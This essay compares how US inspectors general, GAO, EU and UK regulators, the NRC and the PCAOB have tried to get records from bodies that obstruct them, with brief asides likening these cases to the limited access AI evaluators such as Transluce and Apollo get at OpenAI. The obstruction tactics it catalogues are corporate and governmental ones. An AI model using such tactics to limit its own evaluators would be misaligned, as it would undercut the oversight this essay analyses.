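For more than 20 years, the Justice Department had given its inspector general even very sensitive material without a legal dispute. In November 2009, the inspector general's office began reviewing how the department used a law that lets it detain witnesses whose testimony it needs. Most of the witnesses it detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were held to testify before a grand jury, a panel that decides in secret whether to bring criminal charges. The reviewers therefore needed grand jury records. Three federal prosecutors' offices and the department's National Security Division supplied theirs.

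In August 2010 the reviewers asked the FBI, which is part of the department, for files on the first of 13 witnesses. In October the FBI replied that secrecy rules barred it from handing over grand jury material. Its lawyers also objected to sharing wiretap and consumer credit information, and listed about ten other categories they might have to withhold, including medical records and anything under a non-disclosure agreement.

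Michael Horowitz, who became the department's inspector general in 2012, told Federal News Network that no law or policy had changed. The FBI had a possible motive for refusing access, because in January 2010 the inspector general's office had used grand jury material to show that FBI staff had improperly sought reporters' telephone records. Horowitz declined to speculate about motives and told Congress he was not alleging malice. The FBI also had an arguable legal case, because the secrecy laws limit who may receive such information and the 1978 Act does not expressly override them.

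The Attorney General or his deputy settled every dispute by giving the inspector general permission to see the records, after finding that the review would help them run the department. At a September 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Access to Justice?* (2014), Conyers credited them with intervening personally at least half a dozen times.

In his written statement for the hearing, Horowitz (2014) still objected to having to ask permission. He argued that the requirement let the leaders of the audited body decide what was relevant to the audit, wasted everyone's time, and made access depend on the goodwill of whoever held those posts next. He added that the Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's lawyers and answers to its leaders, received the same kinds of records without objection. He presumed that the department treated his office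 differently because it was independent. AI evaluators such as Transluce, which must ask OpenAI for any further access, work under a similar arrangement.

The 1978 Act, as amended, already allowed the Attorney General to stop an audit in limited circumstances to protect real secrets, but the Attorney General had to give the inspector general written reasons and send Congress a copy. Horowitz testified that the Attorney General had not used this power during his tenure. Grassley and Conyers thought the department's leaders could delay a review indefinitely by not acting on a request, without ever having to report the delay to Congress.

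### How long the inspector general waited

Horowitz told the House that his office had waited almost a year for the grand jury material on detained witnesses. The office published its review in September 2014, nearly five years after starting it.

In December 2014 Congress tried to enforce access with a rider, a provision attached to the department's annual spending law. The rider, Section 218, barred the department from using the law's funds to deny the inspector general timely access to records. It also required him to report any breach to Congress within five days.

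The rider had a quick effect at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), another part of the department. According to the DOJ OIG's *180 Day Report to Congress on the Impact of Section 218* (2015), the DEA had objected to supplying unredacted material that the OIG requested in mid-November and had failed to produce an email requested in mid-October. Within days of hearing about the rider from Horowitz, the DEA agreed to hand over both.

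The FBI kept to its position. On 15 June 2015 it had still not fully answered any of these requests.

| Review | Request sent | Inspector general's deadline | Wait by 15 June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the FBI decides on security clearances | 8 September 2014 | 30 January 2015 | Nine months |
| The FBI's use of bulk telephone records | 10 October 2014 | 23 January 2015 | Eight months |
| The DEA's use of subpoenas (FBI records) | 20 November 2014 | 13 February 2015 | Almost seven months |

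The FBI missed these deadlines partly because it was reading emails to find anything it believed it should withhold. Through this kind of review, an auditee that objects to a few pages can delay the release of thousands. The delay mattered especially for the telephone review because the law authorising the collection of those records was due to expire in June 2015, and Congress needed the findings before then.

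Horowitz sent Congress four letters about the FBI's failures to provide documents for five reviews and investigations. In response, the FBI produced the outstanding documents for four of the five, with redactions. But it also raised two new legal objections and did not change its view of what it had to give him. Meanwhile, the department asked Congress to drop the rider from the next year's budget.

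The DEA was also slower to change than the first results suggested. Horowitz's office, the DOJ OIG, started auditing the DEA's use of confidential informants in February 2014. The DEA tried to stop the auditors from watching it review informants' files, and held back records for months at a time. After 17 months, the office had managed only a limited review, but its *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Confidential Source Policies* (2015) still found that the DEA used more than 240 long-term informants without rigorously reviewing them.

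Horowitz (2016), in *Oversight of the Drug Enforcement Administration*, wrote that the DEA's significant resistance ended in May 2015, five months after the rider became law. The agency's administrator, Michele Leonhart, left the same month. Her departure may have improved access as much as the rider did, although she had released records when Horowitz appealed to her personally.

### The legal opinion of July 2015 and the 2016 Act

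In May 2014 the Deputy Attorney General asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to settle the dispute. The executive branch treats this office's opinions as binding, so lawyers inside the audited department were deciding what its auditor could see, and they took 14 months to do it.

The Department of Justice (2015) opinion, dated 20 July, largely supported the FBI. According to Horowitz (2015) in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, the lawyers found no clear indication that Congress meant the 1978 Act to override the laws protecting grand jury, wiretap and credit information. The inspector general could therefore see such records only if an exception in one of those laws applied, and the department's employees would decide whether it did.

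One exception covers "attorneys for the government". According to the opinion, lawyers at the Office of Professional Responsibility qualified because the Attorney General could in principle assign them criminal cases, although Horowitz knew of none who had handled one in that role. The opinion said his own lawyers did not qualify, even though two federal judges had ruled in the 1990s, at the department's urging, that they did. It called his reading of the budget rider "plausible" but rejected it because the rider did not expressly set aside the secrecy laws.

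Wanting clear words from Congress before concluding that one law overrides another is reasonable, but more than 1,000 federal laws restrict disclosure, so applying that principle here threatened to undermine the promise of access to "all records". Inspectors general at other agencies already had similar trouble. The Commerce Department's inspector general could not complete an audit because the department's lawyers thought that sharing the records might break another law.

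Congress then passed a more explicit rider. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* that the Justice Department "may (and must)" disregard the secrecy limits when giving records to the inspector general. That solved the problem only until the end of the fiscal year.

The Inspector General Empowerment Act made the change permanent in December 2016. It gives inspectors general timely access to their agencies' records despite any other law, unless that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access. A council representing 72 inspectors general had asked for almost the same rule in August 2015. Grassley and Conyers thought they had voted for this right in 1978, but Congress needed two riders and the Act to secure it. The Act reversed the 2015 opinion more than six years after the FBI's first refusal.

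### Dismissing the inspector general

The 2016 Act protects inspectors general's access to records but does not protect them from dismissal. The president can remove most inspectors general in the large departments, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and, under a law passed in 2022, detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen on the same day, effective immediately, without meeting these requirements.

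Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 the federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight. She reasoned that the president could give the required notice and dismiss them again 30 days later, so reinstatement would achieve too little to justify the order.

After that ruling, an inspector general has much the same reason for caution as an AI evaluator who hopes to be invited back. The next inspector general will have the same legal right to records, but a successor the president prefers may choose not to use it.

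### The Accountability Office's demand letters and the Cheney case

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies from outside the executive branch, so a president cannot dismiss its staff for an unwelcome report. If an agency does not provide records within a reasonable time, GAO's head, the Comptroller General, can send the agency's head a formal demand. The agency then has 20 days to explain what it is withholding and why. After that, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the president and Congress, wait another 20 days and ask a federal court to order the agency to hand over the records.

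The president or the White House budget director can block the lawsuit by certifying that the records fall under certain exemptions from freedom of information law and that releasing them would substantially impair the government's work. GAO also cannot sue for some intelligence records.

GAO's first lawsuit against a federal official over access failed. It wanted to know whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met while preparing the government's energy policy. GAO sent a formal demand in July 2001 and sued in February 2002. Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December because the Comptroller General had suffered no personal injury that entitled him to sue. Bates did not rule on whether Cheney had to disclose the records, and Cheney kept them because GAO did not appeal.

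The ruling weakened GAO's later demands for records, because agencies could now doubt that a court would hear its case. In January 2017 Congress responded with the GAO Access and Oversight Act, which authorises the Comptroller General to obtain the records GAO needs, including by suing, and requires courts to recognise that authority. The Act also gave GAO access to a federal database of newly hired workers. It strengthens GAO's position, but Congress can't simply remove the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered an injury, because that requirement comes from the Constitution.

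### Six agencies and the Department of Government Efficiency

Agencies tested GAO's position again during its work on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut costs and modernise technology. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), his order required agency heads to give DOGE's staff full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress worried about the security of personal data in those systems, and GAO examined what had happened at six agencies.

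During the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) 18-month audit of DOGE's data practices, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with GAO. The Department of Education, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration provided incomplete information (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*). Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. GAO could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access or whether DOGE staff had followed security rules (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*).

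GAO had met similar refusals in a separate review of DOGE's staff. *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that GAO could not verify whether all staff members had completed mandatory steps to avoid conflicts of interest.

GAO published what it had in September, warning in the report's title that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that several agencies had kept their systems and data safe. The wording was careful, since missing records do not prove that anyone misused data, but it also denied the agencies a favourable finding they had not supported with evidence. Publicity had not produced the records by the time the report came out, almost three months after DOGE's temporary organisation in the White House closed.

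Veterans Affairs has one of the higher rates among large agencies of implementing its auditor's recommendations. An agency can evidently follow most past recommendations and still refuse to cooperate with a new audit.

### How agencies resist without refusing outright

Agencies seldom need to reject a request in so many words. These disputes produced examples of several other tactics:

- **Legal review of every request.** During an audit of the FBI's cyber work, a witness was ready to hand over an organisational chart. The FBI's lawyers insisted on reviewing it first, and the auditors waited for weeks.
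- **Routing through one office.** The FBI sent all the inspector general's requests to its general counsel. Horowitz compared his staff to opponents in a lawsuit, waiting for the other side's lawyers. They sometimes learned from witnesses that the FBI had left documents out.
- **Partial delivery.** In a review of sexual misconduct cases, the DEA searched its database using only a small fraction of the terms the inspector general had supplied. His office discovered this after it had drafted its report.
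- **Claims of privilege.** The Peace Corps and the Chemical Safety Board restricted or denied their inspectors general access to records, citing legal privileges or other laws.
- **Denying the auditor's authority.** The White House withheld documents from the Justice Department's inspector general during his review of Operation Fast and Furious, in which federal agents let suspected traffickers buy guns. It described itself as "beyond the purview" of his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House aide declined to cooperate in Fast and Furious probe* (2012).
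- **Waiting for people to leave.** Horowitz testified that officials under review frequently retired or changed jobs before his office could finish.

Some of these actions may have been innocent. The White House was right that it is not part of the Justice Department, and a careless employee could have run the DEA's search. These records also don't prove that any agency deliberately waited for officials to leave. Either way, the auditor loses time or evidence, and a court or Congress has less to act on when an agency has never formally refused.

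### What ended the disputes

| Dispute | Outcome | What brought it about |
|---|---|---|
| FBI and the inspector general, 2010 to 2016 | Access restored | A new statute, after two budget riders |
| DEA and the inspector general, until May 2015 | Access improved | Appeals to the administrator and a budget rider, perhaps helped by new leadership |
| Commerce Department and its inspector general | Audit not completed | No remedy by August 2015 |
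| Vice President Cheney and GAO, 2001 to 2002 | Records withheld | A court ruling against GAO |
| Six agencies and GAO, 2025 to 2026 | Report published with gaps | No remedy by publication |

Congress gave the auditors their most effective help, but it acted slowly. Inspectors general also had unusually broad support in the FBI dispute. Forty-seven of them signed a letter of protest in 2014, and members of both parties backed them. An auditor whose work embarrasses the party in control of Congress may not get that help.

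Budget pressure worked best when Congress made the department prove that it had complied. The first rider only prohibited spending money on denying access, so the FBI could continue as before while its lawyers disputed the rider's meaning. For fiscal year 2016, Congress withheld some of the department's money until the Attorney General showed that the department had carried out, or was carrying out, the recommendations from the sexual misconduct review. Horowitz reported that by March 2016 the DEA had implemented every recommendation addressed to it.

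## Entry, seizure and fines against obstructive companies

American agencies and their auditors mostly argued about whether the auditor could see the records. A regulator investigating a private company also has to worry that the company will delete or lock away its records before investigators arrive.

A regulator's mildest power is the information order, which obliges a company to answer questions or hand over documents by a set date. It requires few resources and can cover records held in another country, but the company does the searching. With a warrant, officials can enter a building and search it themselves. Some regulators can also arrive without warning, seal rooms overnight and fine a company for obstructing them. A few keep staff on site permanently.

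### Cambridge Analytica and the cost of giving notice

In March 2018 the UK Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, demanded access to the records of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The company missed the deadline. The Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced that she would ask a court for a warrant, which gave the company several days' notice that a search was likely before her officers entered its London offices. In the meantime, auditors working for Facebook entered the offices, and they left only when Denham's office asked them to.

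The law made a slow start likely. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the Commissioner normally had to give seven days' notice and meet with a refusal before a judge could issue a warrant. A judge could waive the notice if the case was urgent or if a warning would defeat the purpose of the search. The notice period spares innocent firms an unnecessary search, but it also gives a guilty firm a week to hide or destroy evidence.

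Officers secured evidence in the search, including computers, servers and many documents. The Commissioner's office did not finish its investigation until 2020. Nobody outside the company can say whether officers would have found more on the day of the first demand.

Denham's office had much less success with a written order. It told SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, to give an American academic the data the firm held on him. The firm ignored the order, and in January 2019 a court fined it £15,000. By then the firm was insolvent, so even a much larger fine would have had little effect.

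Parliament was already debating a new data protection law when the scandal broke, and it strengthened the Commissioner's powers before passing the bill that May. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, her office can inspect private companies without their consent, in some cases without notice, to see how they handle data. It can also ask a court to order a company to supply information. Destroying or concealing information that the office has demanded is now a crime.

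### Uber's locked computers

A regulator with a valid warrant can search the right premises and still obtain very little if the evidence is stored on a server elsewhere. Uber, the ride-hailing company, exploited this in the mid-2010s, when authorities in several countries were investigating whether its service was legal and whether it paid the right taxes.

In May 2015 Quebec's tax authority searched Uber's Montreal office. Local staff alerted headquarters in San Francisco, where colleagues remotely logged off the office's computers, making the files practically inaccessible to the investigators. Internal documents that journalists published in 2022 describe the same response, which staff called a "kill switch", during raids in European cities including Paris and Amsterdam.

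Uber had an innocent use for the software, because a company that holds customers' travel records needs to be able to lock a stolen laptop. A spokesperson for Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, denied that he had ever authorised obstruction of justice and said the tool did not delete anything. Uber later accepted that it should never have used such software to thwart legitimate regulators.

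In Quebec the tactic delayed the authorities. Uber challenged the search warrants, but the judge upheld them and thought that the remote lockout looked like an attempt to obstruct justice. The company then cooperated with a second warrant that expressly covered the files, which the authorities could still get because Uber had locked them instead of destroying them. A regulator that expects this tactic can ask for working access to a company's systems from the start, and can disconnect the machines from the network before staff can call for a remote lockout.

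### A broken seal and deleted messages

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can inspect companies without warning when it suspects them of fixing prices or sharing out markets. Large searches take more than a day, so inspectors lock unread documents in a room overnight and seal the door with a sticker that shows "VOID" if someone peels it off.

In May 2006 inspectors returned to a room they had sealed at the Munich offices of the energy company E.ON and found the word showing on the seal. They had not yet listed the documents inside, so they could not tell whether any were missing. E.ON suggested that vibrations, a cleaning fluid or the age of the sticker might have caused this. The Commission fined the company €38 million in 2008. The EU's courts upheld the fine, agreeing that the Commission did not have to prove that anyone had opened the door, because E.ON was responsible for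 keeping the seal intact.

This rule is sensible. If the Commission had to show which papers were missing, it could fine only companies that removed them carelessly. But the rule also means that E.ON may have paid €38 million for an accident, and the fine gave the Commission's cartel investigators no documents.

Evidence on phones is harder to secure than evidence in a room that can be sealed. In March 2023 the Commission made simultaneous unannounced visits to several fragrance companies and asked to examine the phones of employees at International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), according to Cuatrecasas' *European Commission fines IF&F for obstructing inspection* (2024). A senior employee who had heard about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The company did not report the deletion. The Commission noticed it while examining the phone, according to Clifford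 Chance's *€15.9 million for deleting compromising WhatsApp messages during an antitrust inspection* (2024).

The European Commission fined IFF €15.9 million in June 2024, its first fine for deleting messages from a phone app. One person had deleted them in a few minutes. This breached what the Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) calls "a duty of active cooperation" under EU law, which requires a company to make available all the information it has on the subject of the inspection.

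Visiting several companies on the same day gives inspectors some protection against deletion. A message between competitors is on at least two phones, so if one person deletes it, the other may still have it, either because they didn't think to delete it or because they decided that cooperating was safer. Competitors seldom have copies of each other's internal records, so same-day visits protect those less.

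### X and the researchers it turned away

X, formerly Twitter, obstructed outside researchers rather than inspectors, largely through paperwork. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers prompt access to the platform's public data so that they can study risks such as election interference. This duty has applied to X since 28 August 2023. Without such access, researchers can read posts one at a time but cannot collect enough to study a campaign.

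According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), X had no defined process for assessing applications for the first five months and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent. It told the Commission about only three employees who assessed requests, all part-time. X required applicants to reply within two weeks but sometimes took more than a month to answer them. It would also ask for more detail on one point and then reject the application on another. It turned away researchers based outside the EU, which the law does not permit. Its terms forbade scraping, so rejected researchers could not lawfully collect the same posts themselves.

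X argued that it was balancing the researchers' rights against its own legitimate interests and other laws, and that the Commission had given too little guidance. The second argument has some merit, because the Act was new and had never led to a fine. The first is harder to accept because, as Marsh and Seiling point out, X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month.

The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. Of this, €40 million was for the failures on researcher access and the rest for misleading "verified" badges and a poor archive of advertisements. X also withheld turnover figures that bore on the fine, since the Act caps each fine at 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission counted all the businesses that Elon Musk controls as one undertaking. The European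 Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) records that X gave the turnover of only one holding company when asked for the whole group's. The Commission imposed the fine anyway, reasoning that it was within the cap even on the holding company's turnover and that the group's must be far higher.

X has since promised to comply with the decision, but it is also challenging it in court. On 16 February 2026 X, Musk and the holding company of his AI business, xAI, filed three appeals at the EU's General Court, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. In September the US Justice Department asked the court for permission to intervene on X's side, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine after U.S. seeks to join* (2026). A Commission spokesman said the Commission had "a very solid case".

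Meanwhile, X sent the Commission a plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. It promised to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape public data. A board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to have it audited. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission still accepted the plan on 16 July 2026, after clarifying several points. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an outside audit.

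The audit may not settle much. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) warn that an auditor could confirm that X has an application form and a fee waiver without checking what data researchers receive. They also report that X changed auditors after getting the only critical report in the first round of the Act's audits of platforms' risks. Their own tests of Instagram and TikTok suggest what an auditor could look for. They recorded everything that the platforms showed to dummy accounts around two elections, then requested the same posts through the official research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49 per cent of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the platform sends to an ordinary web browser, and the missing ones included labels showing how TikTok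 had moderated a post.

They had no such measurements for X. But a platform could approve every applicant within days and still hand over data this incomplete. Researchers can detect the gap only if they can collect posts independently, so X's promise on scraping may be the most valuable part of the plan. The promise is limited, because X could still block scrapers by technical means.

Without waiting for the Commission, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, got a court to order X to provide data on posts about the 2026 Hungarian election. Heise's *Data access for researchers* reports that the group had sued X over an earlier project and lost, because the judges did not think the case urgent enough for an interim order. This time it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. X objected that only individuals could be researchers, that the group was an activist organisation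 and that it should have sued in Ireland, where X has its European base. The first court declined to hear the case, but on 17 February 2026 the appeal court ordered X to provide the data until the end of June, with no limit on the amount.

That account comes from *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* by Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for the two organisations behind the lawsuit. They acknowledge that other German courts do not have to follow the ruling and that few research groups can afford to sue a platform. Still, the group got an enforceable order before the vote for the specific data it needed. By then, the Commission's case had run for more than two years without producing even an action plan.

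### Inspectors who never leave

A regulator does not need to plan raids if it keeps inspectors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally with at least two resident inspectors at each site. They watch the control room, walk through the plant, read maintenance records and attend the operator's meetings.

Federal rules require a nuclear operator to give inspectors office space and the same immediate, unfettered access as a regular employee, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. AI companies voluntarily promised their embedded evaluators something similar in September 2026. The nuclear operator's staff also may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

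The NRC employs the inspectors and decides where to send them. They may not hold shares in the companies they regulate, and the NRC has generally limited their stay at one plant to seven years. Operators pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but a plant manager who dislikes an inspector cannot choose another.

Inspection has prevented trouble at a nuclear plant. NRC inspectors found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was badly prepared for a flood, and the NRC issued a formal finding against it in October 2010. The operator improved its defences before the Missouri River surrounded the plant the following summer. This is evidence for the value of NRC inspections in general, rather than of resident inspectors alone, since visiting specialists work alongside them.

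Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, is the best-known failure. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Signs had accumulated for years, including rust that repeatedly clogged air filters, but NRC staff on and off the site had failed to connect them. The operator had also given the NRC misleading information about its own inspections of the lid.

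The NRC's conduct in the months before the discovery looks more like capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at plants of this type and drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of the year. The NRC instead let it run until mid-February. Its inspector general later concluded that the NRC had done so largely to spare the company expense. Headquarters made that decision, so rotating the resident inspectors would not have prevented it. The NRC had access to the evidence, but its staff still had to recognise it and be willing to shut down a profitable plant.

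### When obstruction pays

A company that thinks only about money will obstruct when

*B* > *p* × *F*,

where *B* is what it gains by obstructing, *p* is the chance that a regulator catches it and makes a fine stick, and *F* is the fine.

The Commission fined X €40 million for shutting out researchers, which gives a real value for *F*. The published decision redacts the turnover of X Holdings, which owned the platform, but states that the combined fine of €120 million was within 6 per cent of that turnover. The turnover must therefore have been at least €120 million ÷ 0.06, or €2 billion. So the €40 million was at most 2 per cent of one year's turnover, a third of what the cap allowed, for a breach that had lasted 27 months. Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the total as lower than expected. The Commission counted the novelty of the law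 in X's favour.

Rejected researchers complain, so detection was almost certain. The fine is less certain to survive the appeal. If X's lawyers put the chance of that at 70 per cent, the expected fine is €28 million.

Fees from researchers could hardly have made the refusals worthwhile. At $5,000 a month and the exchange rate in the decision, X would have needed about 320 research teams paying throughout the 27 months to collect €40 million. Any larger benefit would have to come from avoiding scrutiny. The European Commission lists this as a possible gain, because it might have brought in more advertising, but doesn't estimate its value. Without an estimate, nobody can say whether the fine was large enough. Companies may also have non-financial motives, and X's owner has been very public about his hostility to the EU's rules.

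The sum is more worrying for destroyed evidence. EU competition law caps the fine for obstructing an inspection at 1 per cent of turnover and the fine for a cartel at 10 per cent. Suppose that a company faces the maximum in both cases, and that deleting some messages cuts the chance of a cartel fine by *d*. The deletion gains the company *d* × 10 per cent of turnover and costs it *p* × 1 per cent, so it pays when

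*d* > *p* / 10.

If inspectors catch half of all deletions, deleting evidence pays whenever it lowers the chance of a cartel fine by more than five percentage points. If they catch every deletion, the threshold is still only ten points, and deleting a message that agrees prices with a competitor could easily lower the chance by more than that.

Actual fines are usually well below both caps, and the Commission can raise a cartel fine if the company obstructed the inquiry, which makes deleting messages less attractive to the company. But a manager who deletes them may be protecting their own career, while the shareholders pay the fine. Criminal liability for individuals, as in Britain's 2018 Act, addresses this problem better than a larger corporate fine would.

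Daily penalties work better than a single fine for past conduct when a company is still refusing to comply, because the amount owed grows with each day of refusal. The Digital Services Act allows penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with a decision. For X Holdings, with annual turnover of at least €2 billion, the maximum would be at least €274,000 a day, and the total would exceed the €40 million fine in less than five months. Daily penalties can secure evidence only while it still exists.

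Investigators secured the evidence at Cambridge Analytica by entering its premises with a court's backing, and secured it from Uber with a better-worded warrant. Inspecting the phone itself exposed the deletion at IFF. Resident inspectors get evidence routinely, however well they then use it. The fines on E.ON and IFF punished conduct only after it had put evidence at risk, though they may have deterred other companies.

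The fine against X, backed by the threat of daily penalties, has led the company to promise access in future. That cannot fully make up for the research X prevented, because some public posts later become unavailable. On TikTok, Bekavac and Palmieri found that between 18 and 23 per cent of the posts they had recorded became unavailable within weeks, and that political posts disappeared about twice as often. If X's posts disappear at a similar rate, a researcher whom X refused in 2024 and admits in 2027 will be able to study only the posts that remain.

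## Refusal that costs a licence, a listing or a clean audit opinion

Investigators who enter a building have to reach the evidence before someone deletes it, and a fine usually comes after the damage. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by making access a condition of something the company needs, such as permission to sell a product or list its shares. The company then has to produce the evidence itself and loses money for as long as it argues. Volkswagen admitted to its defeat device only after regulators refused to certify its next diesel models.

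### American inspectors and Chinese audits

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation, in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It checks the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditors examined and what they concluded. Congress also gave the PCAOB authority over the auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in New York. It inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

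For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities kept the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, from fully inspecting accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. They used "state secrets" laws to do so, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). The PCAOB could not search an office in Beijing, and an accounting firm that handed over its papers without permission risked punishment at home. The refusal had little consequence for China, because Chinese companies went on raising money from American investors.

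In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which penalises such refusals. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) determines whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then identifies the listed companies that use those firms. After a company has been identified for three consecutive years, its shares can no longer trade on American markets. The penalty gave listed companies a strong reason to press the Chinese government to open their auditors' files, which they had no power to open themselves.

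The PCAOB made its first determinations against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It counted 15 accounting firms based there that had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion. By December 2022, the SEC had conclusively identified more than 170 companies, according to the National Law Review.

In March 2022 the PCAOB opened three investigations of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and began asking for documents. The China Securities Regulatory Commission started helping to supply them in April, and on 26 August the two sides signed an agreement. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three conditions for complete access:

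- The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
- Its staff see complete working papers, with nothing removed, and can keep what they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

Apollo's terms at OpenAI are much narrower.

After the agreement was signed, the PCAOB tested whether it would actually get access. It sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks, a team more than twice the usual size. The inspectors deliberately chose the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They also set two deadlines for transferring documents, and the Chinese authorities met both. When one firm disclosed relevant new information on the first day of fieldwork, the inspectors added another audit to their list.

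On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had complete access and withdrew its earlier determinations. Its chair, Erica Williams, warned that this was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms (PCAOB, 2022). By the end of the month Congress had cut the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so any future refusal could lead to a ban a year sooner.

### What the first inspections found

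The inspectors examined eight audits, four at KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG's audits and three of PwC's. Such a deficiency means the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work on the company's accounts or financial controls. According to CFO Dive, some of the problems were in the auditors' tests of controls and their work on revenue.

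The accounts may still have been accurate, since an auditor can do too little checking and miss nothing. Seven failures in eight audits also can't be used to estimate the failure rate of Chinese audits generally, because the PCAOB looks for risky audits and had chosen some that China considered sensitive. It said the results were consistent with first inspections in other countries. But investors had relied on these firms' opinions for years while no American inspector could check whether the auditors had done the work.

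The two firms had a 40 per cent share of the market for auditing US-listed companies with auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. The PCAOB expected to have inspected firms with 99 per cent of that market by the end of 2023. Its first settlements with firms there since the Act brought $7 million in penalties against two PwC affiliates, according to Compliance Week's *All Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act articles*.

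### Why China changed its position

Williams said the access "was only possible because of the leverage" that Congress had created. She had an interest in saying so, because the Act had strengthened her agency, but the timing supports her. More than ten years of negotiation had failed, and China signed 20 months after the Act passed and eight months after the first determinations. The agreement also covered all three conditions the PCAOB needed to satisfy the Act, when China could have offered less if it had wanted only to improve relations.

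China's economy was also suffering under Covid restrictions at the time, which gave Beijing a reason to reassure foreign investors. Chinese share prices soared when the inspectors finished their work in Hong Kong, though The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends* attributes the rise partly to hopes of looser Covid rules. The weak economy may have made China more willing to compromise, but it also made the threat of losing American capital more serious, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the threat.

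Intelligize's *Chinese Companies Delist from U.S. Exchange as Audit Conflict Persists* reported that some Chinese companies had also left an American exchange during the dispute. If the companies with the most sensitive records were leaving, China had less to protect by refusing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the inspectors still chose audits of state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, and saw those files unredacted.

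Orrick (2022), another law firm, dates the softening of China's position to April 2022. That was before the agreement but well after the first determinations, when companies already faced one of the three years that would lead to a ban. A single case cannot show what China would have done without the Act, but the Act explains both the timing and the completeness of the access better than the other explanations do.

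### The agreement in 2026

The PCAOB can reverse its decision if China obstructs an inspection, without waiting for an annual review. By 2025 it was in its fourth year of inspections. A PCAOB board member said in the speech *Financial Statement Auditors* that the PCAOB had reported critical findings at every firm it had inspected in China and Hong Kong.

In the same speech, the board member described a possible way around the Act. About 70 companies based in mainland China had listed in the United States so far that year, and most used auditors outside China. The trading ban applies to companies whose auditors have an office in a place that blocks the PCAOB. A Chinese company with an auditor elsewhere might therefore keep its listing even if Beijing withdrew access, although most of the evidence about its business would still be in China. The board member promised to scrutinise these audits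 closely.

In May 2025, officials from 23 US states doubted that inspections could be sufficient while the Chinese government was obscuring information about companies in other ways (Utah State Treasurer, *Letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins from 23 State Officials*, 2025). In February 2026, after suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into how robust the inspectors' access was (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026).

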